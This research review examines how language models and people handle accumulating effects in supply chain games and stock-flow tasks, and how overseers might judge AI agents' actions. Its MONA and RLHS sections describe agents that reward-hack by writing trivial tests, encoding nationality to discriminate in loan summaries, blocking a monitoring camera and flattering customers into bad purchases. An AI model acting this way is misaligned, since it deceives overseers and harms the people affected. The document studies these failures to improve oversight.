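Jiang and colleagues compared how their simpler language models and two groups of people played the beer game. The median variance of orders was 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4.1, close to the 20 and 31 for the two groups of people. The mean variances were 39 and 58 for the models, but 8,434 and 1,148 for the people. A researcher who relied on these models would learn something about typical players but miss most of the extreme ones. This is a serious limitation because one person ordering thousands of cases can ruin a team.

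In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied the models' attitude to risk. The bullwhip effect was strongest when models prioritized avoiding shortages. That fits the idea that players order extra because they fear running out, but the researchers had defined caution as a tendency to order too much, so the result partly follows from their definition.

### Stock-flow problems

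There seems to be no published test of language models on the department store or bathtub task. The closest is a study by Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, which gave three models the midterm and final from a course that 28 students had taken. The course instructor graded the answers:

| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Student average |
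|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Final | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Midterm question on drawing stocks and flows | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat the average student on both exams, but all three models did worse on the midterm question that required drawings. They had to draw a stock given its inflow and outflow, and the net flow given a stock.

The models often described the curve in words instead of drawing it, and most of the descriptions were reasonable, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood accumulation. The only instruction was to answer the exam questions, so a clearer request might have produced better drawings. The students had also been studying stocks and flows, which makes them a tougher comparison than the untrained students in most bathtub experiments.

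The original department store graph and its answers have been published, so a model tested on them may have seen them in training. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) raised this concern about reasoning problems copied from human studies. In a bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2024) reported that a model solved a well-known logic puzzle about a birthday perfectly but consistently failed when the names or dates were changed. A fair test of stock-flow reasoning would therefore need new graphs, with the lines crossing at different times.

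The beer game has the same weakness. The prompt that Long and colleagues used names the game, and many published descriptions explain that customer demand rises from four cases to eight and stays there. A model that had retained this from its training data could predict future demand, which the students had to guess. But most of the models ran up high costs in the game, which suggests that they either hadn't retained the pattern or couldn't use it well.

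## Judging an AI agent's action before its effects build up

A company that uses a language model to place orders may want a person to approve each one. An overseer, meaning a person who approves, scores or rejects an AI agent's actions, usually has to decide before seeing the effects. Overseers can also influence an agent much earlier, when developers train it on people's scores.

When an overseer scores an action immediately, the score includes a forecast of what the action will lead to. Developers could instead wait for the results, or simulate them, before asking for the score. Two papers from 2025 make opposite recommendations about whether to score an action before or after its results are seen.

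### Training on a forecast

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more common. An action usually gets credit for later rewards as well as its own, so an agent can learn to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, as a factory manager does when stopping machines for maintenance. But it can also learn to use its early steps to set up a trick that earns a high reward for work nobody wants. Researchers call this multi-step reward hacking.

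Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent it. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent on one step at a time and replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast. Training favours actions that make these sums large:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent then gains nothing from setting up a trick unless the overseer thinks the setup is a good idea in itself.

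The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was given a list-sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The agent earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

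In another task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

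In the remaining task, the agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. It could earn more reward by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the released data, the agent cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

No human overseer took part in these experiments. Language models scored the tests and summaries, and a formula calculated the approval in the grid experiment. The results are good evidence that MONA can remove the incentive for multi-step tricks, but they don't show that people can make the forecasts it needs.

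### How accurate the forecast has to be

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best possible behaviour if the approval for each step matches its true future value. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Real forecasts contain errors. When the researchers added random errors to the approval the agent received on the grid, it solved the task less reliably, but letting it plan several steps ahead allowed it to perform well again without cheating. Random errors are a mild test, though, because someone who overlooks a slowly growing harm makes an error in the same direction at every step, and those errors add up instead of cancelling out.

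Farquhar and colleagues also warn against basing approval on results. In one version of the loan task, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy by hinting at nationality. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders might foresee that a hidden hint will earn a high reward. The researchers expect it will often be best to ask the overseer how useful an action will be, without showing them what the agent does next.

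An agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand, which is one reason the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. MONA also doesn't address tricks that take a single step, so they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. But small steps could make accumulation harder to notice, because the harm each one adds is easier to dismiss.

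In a 2026 follow-up, Heath replaced the formula on the grid with a program that had learned from examples what to approve. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the original formula. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learned approval is safe.

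### Training on hindsight

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers soon after reading them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. A customer who hears that a television has the screen they want will probably rate the advice highly, whether or not the claim is true. *RLHS* proposes showing raters what happened next, or a simulation of it, before they rate the answer.

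They trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. During training, a larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

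The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making a decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the product:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
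| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. An overseer relying on those first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

Simulated outcomes can be wrong, but using a weaker simulator did little harm in this experiment. A chatbot's advice led to an average score of 0.12 when the researchers used its own model as the simulator, compared with 0.18 when they used the larger model and −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. However, the simulator only had to work out whether a product met a requirement, which was a fixed fact in a table. Simulating how 40 orders will affect a warehouse would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptable simulations.

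They also calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only N steps of the consequences. When the rater compares two ways of behaving, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the rater has to see 21 steps to bring the limit on the error below the gap between the best and worst reward for a single step. If γ is 0.99, the rater has to see 458 steps. If later effects count in full, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the error.

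Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight can help reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but can also encourage multi-step tricks. The disagreement depends largely on whether the outcome measure is right. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the customer got a suitable product, which is what the customer wanted. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded discrimination, so an agent that learned from outcomes learned to discriminate.

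Good outcome measures are harder to find when effects are slow. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, argues that the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers train on substitutes that they can measure quickly, such as engagement.

Users may also rate real conversations differently once the consequences have arrived. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The Decoder reports that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this more favourably than average, but gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted on what the chatbot told them. These were different conversations, not the same people rating the same advice twice, so hindsight may not explain the whole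 difference.

Other work applies hindsight to agents that act over longer periods. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) describes a supply chain agent whose actions get one score immediately and another once later effects appear. A cheap contract can score well at first but poorly months later, once tariffs arrive. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that an outcome doesn't show whether the agent could have anticipated it. An overseer who scored only outcomes would penalize a sensible order ruined by an unexpected port strike.

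### Forty steps that each look worthwhile

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps. Each one gains 1 unit but makes every later step 0.06 units worse, like a small shortcut in a program. An overseer who looks ten steps ahead calculates 1 − 10 × 0.06 = +0.4 and approves. Near the end the forecast is even better, because fewer steps remain to be made worse. The overseer therefore approves all 40 steps, and the run ends at

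40 − 0.06 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 40 − 0.06 × 780 = −6.8

| Step | Drag from earlier steps | Balance for the step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 | +0.46 | 7.30 |
| 17 | 0.96 | +0.04 | 8.84 |
| 18 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 8.82 |
| 34 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 2.34 | −1.34 | −6.80 |

To value a step correctly, the overseer has to count its effect on every remaining step. The first step lowers the total value of the 39 later steps by 2.34 units, so its net value is −1.34. Each of the first 23 steps loses more value than it adds, and only the last 17 are worthwhile.

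Looking 16 steps ahead instead of ten wouldn't help, because every step would still appear to gain at least 0.04 units. An overseer who looked 17 steps ahead would reject the first 23 steps and approve the rest. If rejected steps have no effect, the run would end at +8.84. The change is this sudden only because all the steps are alike, but an overseer in a real case wouldn't know how much further ahead they needed to look.

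Neither training method solves this by itself. Under MONA, an overseer who forecasts only ten steps ahead would train the agent to take every step. Training on hindsight would do the same if the rater saw only the consequences over the next ten steps.

### Whether people's errors carry over to overseers

No published experiment seems to test how well overseers judge an agent whose actions have accumulating effects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people overseeing computer-using agents locate and define errors. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when users should confirm an agent's steps, given that early errors can cause later ones.

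*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes what may be the closest experiment, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a problem. This makes overconfidence a concern, but it doesn't show how people judge harm that builds up, so we have to compare an overseer's task with the tasks in earlier experiments.

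Stock-flow failure seems the most likely error to carry over. An approval request typically shows a change, such as 200 new lines of code or an order for 50 cases, and may not show how much is already there. To notice a build-up, the overseer has to remember earlier requests and add them together. Many people failed the department store task even when they could see both flows. But most people could say whether a stock was rising when asked directly, and software can easily add up the changes.

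Overseers may also neglect the supply line. When an agent proposes another order, the screen may not show the ones it placed last week. An overseer's task may be easier than a beer game player's, though, because the overseer only has to judge whether the agent's amount is reasonable, while the player had to choose one. Software can also record everything pending. But Wu and Katok's players could see their total beer on order and still produced a bullwhip effect, so a record may not be enough.

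When something goes wrong, an overseer has to find the action that caused it among perhaps hundreds of steps. Participants in most laboratory experiments had to work from memory, but an overseer has a log and can sometimes restore an earlier state, change one action and run the agent again.

Canale and Soulis (2026) used this method in *ReplayRCA* to test how well language models correct other agents' mistakes in simulated office work. A strong model did 17.1 percentage points worse when it had to correct the last step than when it could choose which step to correct. The most useful correction was therefore often at an earlier step, which people might miss if they look for a cause close to the failure.

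Overseers who approve a quick gain that causes growing problems may foresee those problems but have an incentive to approve it anyway. A team leader who has to deliver on Friday has the same reasons as the programmer to accept a shortcut. An independent reviewer benefits less from the shortcut and may be more willing to reject it. But if developers complain about every rejection and nobody blames the reviewer for next year's slow progress, the reviewer has a reason to approve it too.

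Overseers also judge actions instead of choosing them, so they avoid some of the difficulties people have when running a simulated factory. This helps less during training, when overseers' scores change what the agent does next. An overseer who rewards quick gains will train the agent to propose more of them.

In principle, overseers can take their time and consult other models, but a busy agent may send requests faster than anyone can study them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Frequent checks give people more chances to stop an agent, but they don't help anyone predict the later effects of its actions.

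### Checks for approving an agent's actions

The checks below are inferences from the experiments with people and from related work on software. Nobody seems to have tested them with people overseeing AI agents whose actions have accumulating effects.

An approval request should show the level as well as the change. For example, it could say that an order will raise the stock from 270 cases to 310, and that the stock was 120 in January. The level should probably be more prominent than the change, because seeing the changes can mislead people about the level. Spiller and colleagues showed people a growing total, and fewer of them forecast that it would keep rising when a chart of its shrinking yearly increases appeared beside it.

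*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes checking a whole software system after every round of changes to make sure it is at least as good as before. Passing the tests for each change isn't enough. The paper cites a study by Shukla and others in which language models repeatedly revised code, and the number of security vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in early rounds to 6.2 by rounds eight to ten. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would be sensible, because a 1 percent decline is easy to miss, but 40 in a row reduce quality by about a third.

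The request should also list pending effects and include them in the calculation, because people may ignore a separate list. If a shop has four cases, wants 12 and has 20 on order, the overseer should see that the shop will have 24 cases when the order arrives if it sells none before then.

Before approving a step, the overseer could write down a forecast of its effects up to the end of the run. In the experiment on vaccination totals, making a forecast first helped people choose correctly. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) suggests that the agent should show several simulated futures. In the paper's example, a traveller compares a cheap flight that has a one-hour connection and a 30 percent risk of delay with a later flight that costs $50 more. The paper doesn't test the idea, and it warns that longer simulations are less certain and that a language model's simulations may be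 too optimistic.

Overseers should score whole runs as well as single steps. When Orlanski and colleagues tested coding agents, the average number of functions with at least ten independent paths rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over a run. A reviewer who saw only one stage would have missed most of that growth. But using these scores directly as training rewards could encourage the multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to prevent. It is safer to use them to check the overseer's forecasts and to decide whether the agent should continue.

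Some effects will appear only after the run is over, so someone should also audit a sample of approvals later. The audit date should depend on how long the effects are expected to take, and might be a week after the last delivery, for example. The sample should include actions that seemed successful, because an audit of failures alone can't show how often similar actions turned out well. Comparing the results with the written forecasts would help separate bad judgment from bad luck.

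The person who is best at auditing an agent's past actions may not be the best at approving its actions live. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise 87 runs, in which each could replace one action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. The same may not be true of people, but a company could find out by testing its overseers on both tasks.
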